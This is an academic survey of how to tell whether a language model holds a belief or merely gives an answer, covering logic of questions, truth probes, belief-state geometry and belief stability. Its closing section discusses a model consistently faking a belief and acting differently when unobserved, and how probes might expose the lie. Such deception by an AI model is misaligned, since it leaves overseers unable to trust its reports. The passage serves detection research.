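A more basic obstacle to separating belief from answering with this framework is that the map depends only on a network's visible neurons, typically the inputs and outputs, and not on the hidden ones in between. Two networks that give the same output for every input therefore get the same N, even if one looks up the answers and the other calculates them. The definition allows us to count some internal neurons as visible, and for a language model we would have to, but then we would also have to say what their values mean.

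### How much depends on the mapping

Without limits on how we map a network's states to sets of possible worlds, we can make the network mean anything. If a network always settles into the same state, we can map that state to the worlds where Chip's code is 107, or to the worlds where Michigan had 120 murders, and the network will encode whichever we chose. d'Avila Garcez and Odense connect this with an old argument in the philosophy of mind. John Searle said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because with enough freedom in labelling the wall's physical states, we can match them to the program's steps. Hilary Putnam had argued that every physical system implements every automaton in this sense.

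The two-neuron network shows the same thing on a small scale. If a 1 on the second neuron means that B is false, and nothing else changes, the network encodes "exactly one of A and B is true". The most common kind of map, neurons-as-atoms, excludes this reading because it requires the same rule for reading every neuron's value. But the second neuron can still stand for C instead of B, and then the network encodes "A and C have the same truth value".

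Training a network to obey a rule doesn't determine the meanings either. Suppose we show a network pairs of handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and train it only to report whether the two digits differ. It can do this perfectly while classifying every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. d'Avila Garcez and Odense call cases like this reasoning shortcuts, because the network satisfies the rule under an interpretation nobody intended.

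Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that in a good map, small changes in a network's state should correspond to small changes in the worlds it stands for. Some philosophers replying to Searle require that the physical states carry information about the outside world, or that the parts of the system relate to each other as the parts of the computation do. Others require that the computation benefit the organism. Similarly, d'Avila Garcez and Odense look for maps that are relevant to how well a network learns its data, but they say no one has yet produced general conditions. A reasonable minimum is that a map fitted to some of a network's behaviour should predict behaviour it wasn't fitted to. The map from Searle's wall to WordStar fails this test, because we can write it down only after we know what WordStar does.

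Networks also tend to match a set of statements only approximately. d'Avila Garcez and Odense measure the match with a number from 0 to 1, which they call fidelity. In their example, three output neurons give the statements Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ the probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. The fidelity to "Y₁ and Y₂ and not Y₃" is then 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192. This multiplication assumes that the three statements are independent, which the outputs don't establish. Without that assumption, the combined statement could have any probability from 0 to 0.4, so even here part of the result comes from the map.

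### Doing without worlds

The other approach makes information states the basic objects. Ciardelli calls it implicit modelling, because the model orders states by strength without describing the information they contain. This looks convenient for neural networks, since a list of activations could be a state without being translated into worlds.

Vít Punčochář has developed several systems of this kind, including one in *Algebras of Information States* (2017). Punčochář and Noguera (2026) give a recent version for first-order logic in *Information Types in Intuitionistic Predicate Logic with Constant Domains*. Their states form an algebra in which any two states s and t have a join, the strongest state that is no stronger than either. If s contains the information that the roll was a one and t that it was a two, their join contains the information that it was a one or a two. Each simple sentence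 p has a weakest state that supports it, and every state at least as strong also supports p. The sets of worlds in the die example are a special case, with union as the join.

Persistence survives the change: a stronger state still supports everything that a weaker one does. So does Split, the principle that a statement can settle a question only by entailing one of its answers. We can see why from the joins:

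1. Suppose that a statement α entails neither φ nor ψ in some model. Then there is a state s that supports α but not φ, and a state t that supports α but not ψ.
2. The join of s and t also supports α, because both lie within the weakest state that supports α.
3. If the join supported φ, then s would too, by persistence. If it supported ψ, so would t. It therefore supports neither.
4. So α doesn't entail the question φ ⩔ ψ.

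Double negation elimination fails for statements, so a state can support "not not p" without supporting p. Suppose the states are the numbers from 0 to 1, where lower numbers are stronger and 0 is contradictory. Suppose also that all and only the states from 0.5 down support p. State 1, the weakest, then doesn't support p. But every state above 0 can be strengthened to a consistent state that supports p, so no consistent state supports "not p". State 1 therefore supports "not not p".

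First-order logic loses a further law. With sets of ordinary worlds, "for every n, not not P(n)" always implies "not not (for every n, P(n))". Punčochář and Noguera give a counterexample with the same numbers, in which exactly the states from 1/n down support P(n), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. By the argument just given, state 1 supports "not not P(n)" for each n, so it supports the first formula. But only the contradictory state 0 is at most 1/n for every n, so no other state supports every P(n). State 1 therefore does not support the second formula.

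We can keep classical logic without going back to worlds. *Possibility Semantics* (2024) describes the standard inquisitive system as a special case of a semantics on ordered states, where the states are the non-empty subsets of a set of worlds. In that semantics, if every way of strengthening a state can be strengthened further until it supports a simple sentence p, the state must already support p. The example with p and 0.5 breaks this condition at state 1.

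Ciardelli objects that we can't check implicit models. Such a model can contain an endless chain of states, each stronger than the last, that all support the same sentences, without specifying what the later states add. In the die example, we can see that {1, 3, 5} should settle parity because all three outcomes are odd. The problem is worse for a neural network, because nothing in its activations marks one state as stronger than another. These logics also assume persistence, meaning that a stronger state still supports every statement a weaker one did. We could treat a language model's state as becoming stronger when it reads more text, but we would have to test whether it continues to accept a statement as it reads on.

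### Worlds that are only partly defined

*Questions and dependency in intuitionistic logic* (Ciardelli, Iemhoff and Yang, 2017) keeps sets of worlds but lets the worlds be incomplete. A statement may be neither true nor false at a world, and other worlds may refine that world by filling in what it leaves open. We can then strengthen an information state either by ruling worlds out or by replacing a world with its refinements. Statements obey intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. Holliday's *Inquisitive Intuitionistic Logic* also studies the logic of questions on an intuitionistic basis.

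In a constructed example, a language model is partway through writing a story about a murder in a country house, and neither the text nor any plan settles who did it. This incomplete world, w, can be refined into w₁, where the butler did it, or w₂, where the chauffeur did. The state for the unfinished story is {w}, while a reader who knows that the story is finished but hasn't reached the last page is in the state {w₁, w₂}. Neither state settles whether it was the butler. But {w₁, w₂} supports the ordinary statement "it was the butler or it wasn't", because one or the other is true in each of its worlds, and {w} doesn't. The logic therefore distinguishes a reader who doesn't know the answer from a story that doesn't have one yet. If worlds had to be complete, both states would be {w₁, w₂}.

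This matters for any system that makes things up as it goes along. If we ask a model who the murderer is in a story it is inventing, it may reply "the butler", and that reply makes the butler the murderer. Before the reply, the question had no answer for the model to believe.

Most of the logic of questions carries over. Ciardelli and colleagues prove that persistence and Split still hold, and that every formula is equivalent to the inquisitive disjunction of its resolutions. An implication between questions still expresses a dependency. They only have to drop the proof system's rule that removes a double negation in front of a statement.

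Some familiar results do change, though:

- "Was it the butler?" now has a presupposition, namely that there is a fact of the matter.
- Suppose that w₁ were the only refinement of w, so that the story could end in no other way. Then {w} would support "it is not the case that it wasn't the butler", but it still wouldn't settle whether it was.
- A dependency can fail in a state with a single world. If the murder happens at night in both w₁ and w₂, learning that it was night doesn't tell us who did it, so in {w} the time of day doesn't determine the culprit. With complete worlds, a single world settles every question, and every dependency holds trivially.

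### Only the states a machine can reach

In the standard system, every set of worlds counts as an information state, including sets that no agent could ever have as its information. A theory of one particular network could admit only the sets that correspond to states the network can be in, but Ciardelli argues against this restriction. It would make implications easier to check, because there would be fewer subsets to go through. Ciardelli compares it to Henkin semantics, which weakens second-order logic to make it more manageable.

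His main example is the die-rolling machine with the three lights. Someone watching it can be in only four states: {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} before the roll, and {1} (red), {6} (green) or {2, 3, 4, 5} (yellow) after it. Only {6} supports "the roll was even", so "even" entails "high" among these states.

In a simpler set-up, someone reveals the exact roll all at once, so the reachable states are the full set and the six single worlds. Every reachable state that settles parity also settles range. Split also fails. The only reachable states that support "the roll was low" are {1} and {2}, and both settle parity, so "low" settles parity without entailing "odd" or "even". The argument for Split relies on the join of two states, but the join of {1} and {2} is {1, 2}, which is not reachable here.

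Image classifiers are often in the same position. d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that a network whose final layer selects exactly one label encodes "exactly one of these labels applies" because of how it is built, whatever its training data. Suppose the labels are "cat", "dog" and "car", and we take the network's states to be its possible outputs. Every state that supports "it's an animal" then also settles whether it's a cat or a dog, because the network has no output for an animal it can't identify.

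A theory of a particular machine should accept such results as facts about that machine, because they are true and useful to anyone who has to predict what it will do. (Ciardelli allows that revising logic in this way is a legitimate project, and says that intuitionistic logic in a sense arises from one.) But the results hold only as long as the machine stays the way it is. If we replace the yellow light with a white one for 2 and 4 and a blue one for 3 and 5, someone can learn that the roll was even without learning that it was high, although nothing about dice has changed. In the same way, adding an "animal" label to the classifier would break the link between animals and the choice of cat or dog.

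So it seems best to use all sets of worlds to describe what a body of information settles, and only the reachable sets to describe which bodies of information the machine can have. If we used only the reachable sets for both, we couldn't describe the state the classifier lacks, one that supports "animal" but leaves "cat or dog?" open.

### A constructed example: support as high probability

Language models produce probabilities, so the obvious way to define support for them is with a threshold. Here is a made-up case. We give a model some text about a shop, followed by a fixed prompt that asks whether a given statement is true. The model *supports* the statement if it gives "yes" a probability above 0.9. To be generous, let us assume that its probabilities are perfectly coherent and come from this table:

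| | Shop open | Shop closed |
|---|---|---|
| Not Sunday | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Sunday | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The probability that the shop is open is 0.87 + 0.05 = 0.92, so the model supports "the shop is open". It also supports "it isn't Sunday", which has the same probability. But the probability that both are true is only 0.87, so the model doesn't support their conjunction. In the standard system, by contrast, supporting "φ and ψ" means supporting φ and supporting ψ.

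Persistence, the rule in the standard system that gaining information never removes support for a statement, also fails. Suppose we add "It's Sunday" to the text and the model updates correctly. The probability that the shop is open drops to 0.05 / 0.08 = 0.625, so the model no longer supports "The shop is open."

Even inferring a conclusion from a conditional and its first half can fail. The conditional "if it isn't Sunday, then it isn't Sunday and the shop is open" is false only if the shop is closed on a day other than Sunday, so its probability is 0.95. The model supports the conditional and its first half, but not its second half.

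These failures affect questions as well as statements. The model settles "Is the shop open?" and "Is it Sunday?", but it supports none of the four combined answers. It has settled the two questions together according to the clause for "and", which only requires it to settle each one, but not according to the theorem about resolutions, which requires it to support a combined answer. These two criteria are equivalent in the standard system but not here, so we have to choose one before we can work out which questions a model has settled from a list of the statements it supports.

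We can't recover a unique set of worlds from the table by taking the smallest set with a probability above 0.9, because two sets tie and the probabilities don't favour either. One contains both "not Sunday" cells and doesn't settle whether the shop is open, while the other contains both "open" cells and doesn't settle whether it is Sunday.

Raising the threshold to 1 would restore the laws. If two statements each have probability 1, so does their conjunction, and correct updating never lowers a probability of 1. But a language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with softmax, a function that in exact arithmetic gives every possible next word a probability above 0. The probability of "Yes" would therefore always be below 1, so the model would not support any statement.

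Real models are likely to be less consistent than this one. A model might assign high probability to "yes" for both a statement and its negation, or change its answer after a sentence unrelated to the shop. The example shows that the laws can fail even without such mistakes.

### Distributions over hidden states

A threshold discards most of the information in the probabilities, so perhaps we should replace the set of worlds with a probability distribution over the situations the model has to tell apart. Some evidence that networks hold this kind of information comes from experiments in which the researchers built the data source and so knew what those situations were.

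Suppose a machine tosses one of two coins. Coin X lands heads 80 per cent of the time and coin Y 20 per cent, and after each toss there is a 10 per cent chance that the machine swaps them. An observer sees the results but not the coin, and at first considers X and Y equally likely. After one head, the probability that the machine used X is 0.8. Allowing for a swap, the probability that it will use X next is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. After a second head, the probability that it will use X next rises to about 0.84. The observer needs only this number to predict the next toss as well as possible, however long the record is. Researchers call such a probability distribution over hidden states a belief state.

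Adam Shai and colleagues, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from sources like this. They found a linear map from the networks' activations to the correct belief states. For one source with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the mapped activations reproduced it. A 2025 follow-up by Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues suggests that the networks compute a restricted version of the probability calculation instead of carrying out the full one step by step. The restricted version is shaped by how a transformer processes all positions in a text in parallel.

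Belief states can differ even when the prediction for the next symbol is the same. For example, if a source emits a random digit, then a dash, then the same digit again, the best prediction after either a 3 or a 7 is a dash, but the symbol after the dash will be a 3 in one case and a 7 in the other. Shai and colleagues found that their networks' activations preserved distinctions that make no difference to the next symbol, although for one source they had to combine activations from several layers to see them.

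These results are hard to extend to a chatbot. The researchers could check the activations against the correct belief states only because they had defined the hidden states themselves, and no one has a list of the hidden states behind the text of the internet. We also can't tell what the network believes from a distribution alone. After two heads in a row, the probability of coin X is 0.84, but we still have to decide whether that counts as believing that the next toss will be with X.

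## How can we test whether a model holds a belief and does not merely give an answer?

No one can calculate the correct belief states for a chatbot, so testers need another way to find out what it believes. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them according to the probabilities they announce. For example, a person announces a probability x that a statement is true, then receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person whose real degree of belief is p has the highest expected payment when they announce x = p. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that this doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it.

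Researchers can read all of a model's activations, change them, and restart the model from exactly the same state, none of which they can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, an internal mark that distinguishes true sentences from false ones and affects what the model writes.

### Four criteria

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that receives some of the model's activations, but not the sentence itself, and outputs "true" or "false". Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements that a representation found by a probe must meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each requirement is a matter of degree.

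*Accuracy* means that the probe mostly classifies statements correctly on subjects where we expect the model to be right. We credit a model with beliefs partly to explain why it does well, and false beliefs wouldn't explain that. To measure accuracy we need statements whose truth is settled, which excludes many that we would most like to ask about, such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". Among settled statements, truth also tends to coincide with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe in 2023 on sentences without negations, and it had evidently learned something other than truth. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

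*Coherence* means that the probe's verdicts fit together. A sentence and its negation should get opposite verdicts, rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change its verdict, and the probe should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". We can test this without knowing which sentences are true. No one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. But coherence is too easy to achieve. If we label each sentence by whether it is true in some possible world, the labels will be perfectly coherent, even if Paris is in Italy in that world.

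*Uniformity* means that one way of decoding works for every subject, so that a probe trained on cities can also read beliefs about medicine. This would let us read a model's beliefs on questions we can't answer ourselves. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, since the direction in activation space that separated true from false seemed to differ between positive and negated statements about cities. If a model tracked the truth in a different way for each subject, Herrmann and Levinstein would say that it has beliefs in some sense, but no single representation that we could call its belief. Uniformity alone is weak evidence that a representation is a belief, because a model might also represent grammatical number in the same way everywhere.

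*Use* means that the model's output depends on the representation in the way it would depend on a belief. Researchers measure this by changing the activations and observing the output. For example, a prompt might say that it is raining and offer an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model picks the umbrella. If researchers then shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it picks the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. But many things affect a model's output without being beliefs, and the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. True beliefs help a model whether its goal is to inform or to deceive, but it would write opposite things in the two cases.

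Even a representation that does well on all four might not be a belief. A model trained to write what people like could well keep track of what most Westerners believe, represent it coherently and uniformly, and use it all the time. Testers can check for this by including questions that most Westerners get wrong, but they can only rule out the alternatives they think of.

### Logging a system's thoughts

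Researchers can use a probe to answer one question at a time. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a more ambitious goal called thought logging. A thought logger would use facts about a system's computation to produce a running list of its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing something. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. The log has to include the attitude as well as the proposition, because believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal.

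A complete log of a system's attitudes may be infinitely long, since anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. One could therefore log only *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at the time and which a network would encode in its activations. *Dispositional* attitudes are usually inactive, and a network would encode them in its weights. A log of occurrent attitudes would never include the driver's belief that a moose is larger than a golf ball. Chalmers also suggests a log that people can query, which could include the moose belief, but its contents would depend on what people think to ask.

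No current method comes close to showing whether a model holds a belief. Researchers can use causal tracing to find the activations that make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then edit the model to say "Rome". The edited model will also advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but when given "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't name the Eiffel Tower. Another method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into millions of features, but most of these represent concepts rather than propositions. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, we still don't know whether the thought is to kill humans or not to kill them. A chain of thought is written in whole sentences, but it often misstates the model's reasons and leaves things out.

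### True, false or neither

A log of beliefs must also be able to show that a belief is missing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that most probes can't do this because they have only two outputs. Let K be what the model has retained from training, and let ζ and ξ be two thresholds. Then a statement φ is, for the model:

- *true* if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ;
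- *false* if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ;
- *neither* if P(φ | K) < ζ and P(¬φ | K) < ξ.

Both names in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" are invented, so the model has no basis for accepting the sentence or its negation. A probe that places truth and falsehood at opposite ends of one axis assumes that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1, so a lack of support for the sentence counts as support for its negation. The probe will therefore tend to indicate that the model believes Staakess is somewhere else. A score of 0.5 doesn't help much, because it can mean either that the model is undecided or that the probe can't read its activations.

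If the two supports are ordinary probabilities, they add up to 1, and a statement is "neither" when P(φ | K) is above 1 − ξ and below ζ. With both thresholds at 0.8, that means between 0.2 and 0.8. Thresholds of 0.4 are too low, because no statement would be "neither" and one with probability 0.5 would be both true and false. The definition also puts Staakess in the same class as "this fair coin will land heads", although a model may know a great deal about the coin.

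Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. It reads every word of a sentence, because the signal of truth may appear at "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" and be gone by the full stop, where most probes are applied. They tested it on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, drugs and the meanings of words. Two-way probes often confidently labelled invented statements as true or false, even when given a way to abstain. Asking the models directly also produced biased answers, with Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct choosing "false" far too often. The three-way probe classified the statements best, and its performance fell the least when it was applied to a new subject. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not opposites, which is evidence that disbelieving a statement involves more than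 a low value on a scale of belief.

They also tested whether the model uses each probe's direction for truth by pushing activations along it and comparing the effect on the correct ending of a sentence with the effect on a random one. At the strongest push, the difference was 0.44 standard deviations for the three-way probe and 0.16 for the simplest two-way probe. Another two-way probe reached 0.41 although it classified statements poorly, so a direction can affect a model's output without reliably indicating what the model believes.

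The main weakness is that the examples of "neither" all contain invented names, so the probe may have learned to recognise unfamiliar names instead of a lack of belief. A harder test would use real places and facts about them that the model never learned. But it is hard to know what a model never learned, and the same problem affects the "true" and "false" labels. We know that Bissau isn't in Congo, but a given model may never have learned about Bissau.

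### One degree of belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder leave the activations alone. Their test asks whether one number per case, inferred from some of a model's outputs, is enough to predict the others. They used 500 cases of each of three kinds:

- a patient's profile from a US health survey, where the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease;
- the transcript of an unfinished game of Werewolf, where the unknown is whether a certain player has the secret role of werewolf;
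- the description of a social science experiment, where the unknown is whether condition A produced a higher average result than condition B.

The model received 16 separate prompts for each case. In three, it had to give the likelihood of the event as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as one of five ranges. In another, it had to make a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve formed four sets of three, and the model should make the same decision on every prompt in a set. One prompt in each set offers a bet that wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is p, the expected gain is pr − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). With r = 4, the model should accept if it thinks the disease is more than 20 per cent likely. In the second matching prompt, the model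 is told to screen the patient if the probability is at least 20 per cent. In the third, it is told that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person.

The inferred degree of belief, z, lies between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)). Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same for all cases, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this the test would be worthless. A single real number has endless digits and could encode any 16 answers, much as a free choice of labels lets Searle's wall run WordStar.

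They fitted the formula to about four fifths of the cases. For each remaining case, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the answers. The nine models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. One measure of success was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which is 0.5 by chance. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weak models scored much lower. For the best models, the predictions remained accurate on a style of decision and a kind of case that were not used to fit the formula. Replacing z with two numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions.

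A tester may not need all 16 prompts. In the best models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers. They measured performance as concordance above 0.5, so if the full set scored 0.90 and the single question 0.87, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93 per cent. This result is encouraging for training models to report their beliefs. In weaker models, the stated probability was a poorer guide, and the models made different choices in equivalent decisions. They often chose an action described as a bet only at a higher probability. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have one degree of belief, which it converts into answers on a different scale each time.

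Each prompt told the model to give its reasoning before it answered, so z describes what the model concluded after working on the case, which it may not have believed beforehand. In another experiment, with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, Smolin and Wilder sampled five pieces of reasoning about each case and then five probabilities from each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A belief measured this way therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the reasoning it produces in a particular run.

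A model's stated probability can also leave out information the model acts on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), by Khurram Yamin and colleagues, tests for this in cases with known outcomes. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20 per cent chance of disease and recommends screening for half of them. If 15 of the 50 it picks have the disease, and only 5 of the other 50 do, its choices contain information that its stated probability left out. If the stated probability were the model's whole belief, knowing its choice would not help us predict the disease. Smolin and Wilder ran a version of this check on z and found that it left out little in the capable models.

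### States that agree now and differ later

Neither z nor a stated probability shows how firmly the model holds the belief. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content, which is what it currently predicts, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. Suppose an ideal observer doesn't know a coin's bias and initially considers every bias equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the observer gives heads a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2) on the next toss. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 0.5. If the next toss is heads, the probability rises to 3/5 = 0.6 in the first case and to 22/43, or about 0.51, in the second.

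Li and colleagues gave models such beliefs by several routes. They showed a model the full record of tosses, or only a summary of the counts, or told it a rate, or instructed it to assume one. They then added the same new tosses, usually 16 with either a quarter or three quarters heads. To calculate the weight, they fitted the model's new prediction to

c + aπ + Sκ,

where π is the share of heads in the old evidence and κ the share in the new. The number a measures how much of the old belief remains, and S how much the new evidence contributes. With m new tosses, the weight is m · a / S. For the ideal observer, a = n / (n + m + 2) and S = m / (n + m + 2), so the weight is exactly n, the number of old tosses.

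They ran this on nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. For an ideal observer, a record of 64 tosses and a summary of its counts are the same evidence. In the six smaller models, Li and colleagues picked out records and summaries that produced nearly the same estimate, within 0.02, and added the same 16 tosses. In four of the models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record. Only Qwen3-32B treated the two alike. These are the weights for four of the nine models when the question was how likely the next toss was to be heads:

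| Model | Weight of a record of 64 tosses | Weight of a summary of 64 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| ideal observer | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 |

Larger models came no closer to 64 overall. The weight also depended on the question. In Qwen3.5-397B, a summary of 64 tosses counted as much as 25 tosses when the question was about the next toss, and 9 when the question was how many heads to expect in the next hundred. An ideal observer would use the same probability to answer both. Theories of question-sensitive belief allow an agent's answer to vary with the question, but they do not represent how much evidence it would take to change the answer.

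Even the content of a belief could depend on how the researchers measured it. After a record of 64 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities for the next symbol followed the share of heads fairly closely, with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. But when the model was asked how many heads to expect in a hundred tosses, the slope was 0.02. Stating a rate to the model changed its answer but hardly changed its next-symbol probabilities.

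Li and colleagues also set beliefs with a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards some output. They took the average difference between the activations for records with 75 and 25 per cent heads and added it once, at the end of a record. The model then predicted the next toss as if it had seen a different record. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, this change faded faster than a belief based on real records. After 16 new tosses, at most 12 per cent of the change remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24 per cent in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42 and 43 per cent for the belief based on real records. A neutral passage of the same length, about a town library, left the change in place, so the fading was due to the new evidence.

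In Qwen3.8-27B, the steered belief survived about as well as a natural one: 40 per cent of the steered belief remained, against 29 per cent of the natural one. This may be because three quarters of the model's layers carry forward a running state instead of looking back at the earlier text. But it was the only model of that kind in the steering test, and it is also newer than the other two.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that these models don't keep a count of their evidence. They reread the text each time they answer, and a steering vector leaves no text to reread. In support of this, when three of the models reasoned first and wrote the counts down, 64 tosses counted as between 58 and 67 tosses, whether the tosses were presented as a record or as a summary. The answers followed the written counts even when the model had miscounted.

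A model's present answer therefore doesn't identify its belief state. More questions would be enough to identify an ideal observer's. We could ask how likely heads would be on the following toss if the next one landed heads, and the replies of 0.6 and 0.51 would distinguish the two observers. Similarly, in the die example, a question about how the outcome depends on the range distinguished "the roll was prime" from no information. But a language model's reply to a hypothetical question may not match what it does when the evidence arrives, and Li and colleagues leave open whether models can predict their own revisions. It is safer to supply the evidence and observe how the model's answers change.

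### Neighbouring questions and pressure

Beliefs about facts are harder to test than beliefs about coins because there is no formula for how much new evidence should change the model's belief in a fact. In *Illusions of Confidence*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 33.8 per cent. The 30 repetitions had shown little more than that the model's answers were reliable under one set of conditions.

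Their alternative is to ask about related facts as well. For the question "Who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012?", the neighbouring questions might cover the rest of that mathematician's career. The score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the neighbouring questions. If the model always answers seven of eight neighbouring questions correctly and answers the eighth correctly in a tenth of attempts, the geometric mean is 0.1 to the power of 1/8, or about 0.75. If it never answers one of them correctly, the score is 0.

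Xu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 facts with about eight neighbours each. Among facts that a model always got right on its own, they compared the 35 per cent with the highest scores and the 35 per cent with the lowest. When other agents interfered, accuracy dropped by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | High neighbour score | Low neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 16.0 | 25.7 |
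| Qwen3 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo2 | 18.7 | 28.3 |

The score clearly has some predictive value, but even well-supported answers often changed. It also depends on whether answers are correct rather than consistent, so a model with a false but perfectly coherent picture of someone's career would score badly. The score may measure knowledge of a subject more than firmness of belief.

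Researchers can avoid part of this problem by planting a false fact in the model. *Believe It or Not* (2025), by Stewart Slocum and colleagues, judged planted facts by how widely the model applied them, how well they withstood scrutiny, and whether they resembled the model's other beliefs in its activations. Training a model on synthetic documents that treat the fact as true did well on all three. Putting the fact in the prompt or editing the model's weights had shallower or less reliable effects, even though either can produce the planted answer to a direct question.

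*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures how well a belief holds up against the model's other commitments. It builds on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's view that a belief must remain probable enough given anything the agent doesn't disbelieve. Graded stability is the share of other statements x, among those the model doesn't disbelieve, for which P(belief | x) stays above the threshold for belief.

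The model in the shop example believed "the shop is open", with probability 0.92 and a threshold of 0.9. Learning that it was Sunday would end that belief, but this doesn't count against the belief's stability, because the model disbelieves that it is Sunday. The belief is less stable because of statements like "it's Sunday or the shop is closed". The model gives this statement probability 0.13, slightly too high for disbelief, and learning it would lower the probability that the shop is open to 0.05 / 0.13, or about 0.38. If we treat statements that are true in the same cells of the table as one, there are nine statements besides "the shop is open" that the model doesn't disbelieve. Seven of them leave the probability that the shop is open above 0.9, so the belief's stability is 7/9, or about 0.78.

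Dies and colleagues estimated these probabilities in real models by training the three-way probe on sentences of the form "Given x, P". Across 12 models, average stability was typically 0.88 for beliefs about cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for drugs. They then paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability and challenged the model about each one three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and included zero in 24. Their measure of movement also counts both increases and decreases in confidence. High stability isn't always good, because a false belief that no evidence can change would score well.

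### Is this only predictability?

Someone could accept all these results and still deny that they concern belief. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge this about their own results. A thermometer with both Celsius and Fahrenheit scales would pass a simple version of their test, since one hidden quantity predicts both readings. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses thermometers as a difficulty for pure interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if we can interpret it as having them. Some philosophers respond by adding background conditions that a thermometer wouldn't meet.

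Dispositionalists reply that the objection relies on too strict a standard for belief. They hold that believing something is just being disposed to act and reason in certain ways, so a test that predicts what a system will do in new situations is a test of belief. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a wider version that also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, and no test in this section could establish those. *AI Wellbeing* argues that most theories don't require consciousness for belief, and that every viable narrow version of dispositionalism implies that language agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs.

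The coin experiments make this reply more plausible because they show that a disposition is more than a present answer. A steered model and one that has seen the matching record may agree on the next toss but respond differently to new evidence. They then have different dispositions, so a dispositionalist can say they hold different beliefs. The reply also addresses most of the worry about thermometers. A thermometer has almost no behaviour to predict apart from its two readings. It doesn't take bets, answer related questions or weigh new evidence against old.

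Consistent deception is harder to detect. If a model pretended in all 16 answers that a patient was healthy, Smolin and Wilder's method would infer a low z and attribute to the model the belief it was faking. A dispositionalist can say that the model would behave differently if it thought no one was watching, but a tester may be unable to create that situation. Internal evidence could help. Goldstein and Levinstein treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate tests of belief, and find the evidence about dispositions inconclusive. If a probe that met the four criteria on other subjects indicated "ill" while all 16 answers implied "healthy", a tester would have good reason to suspect a lie.

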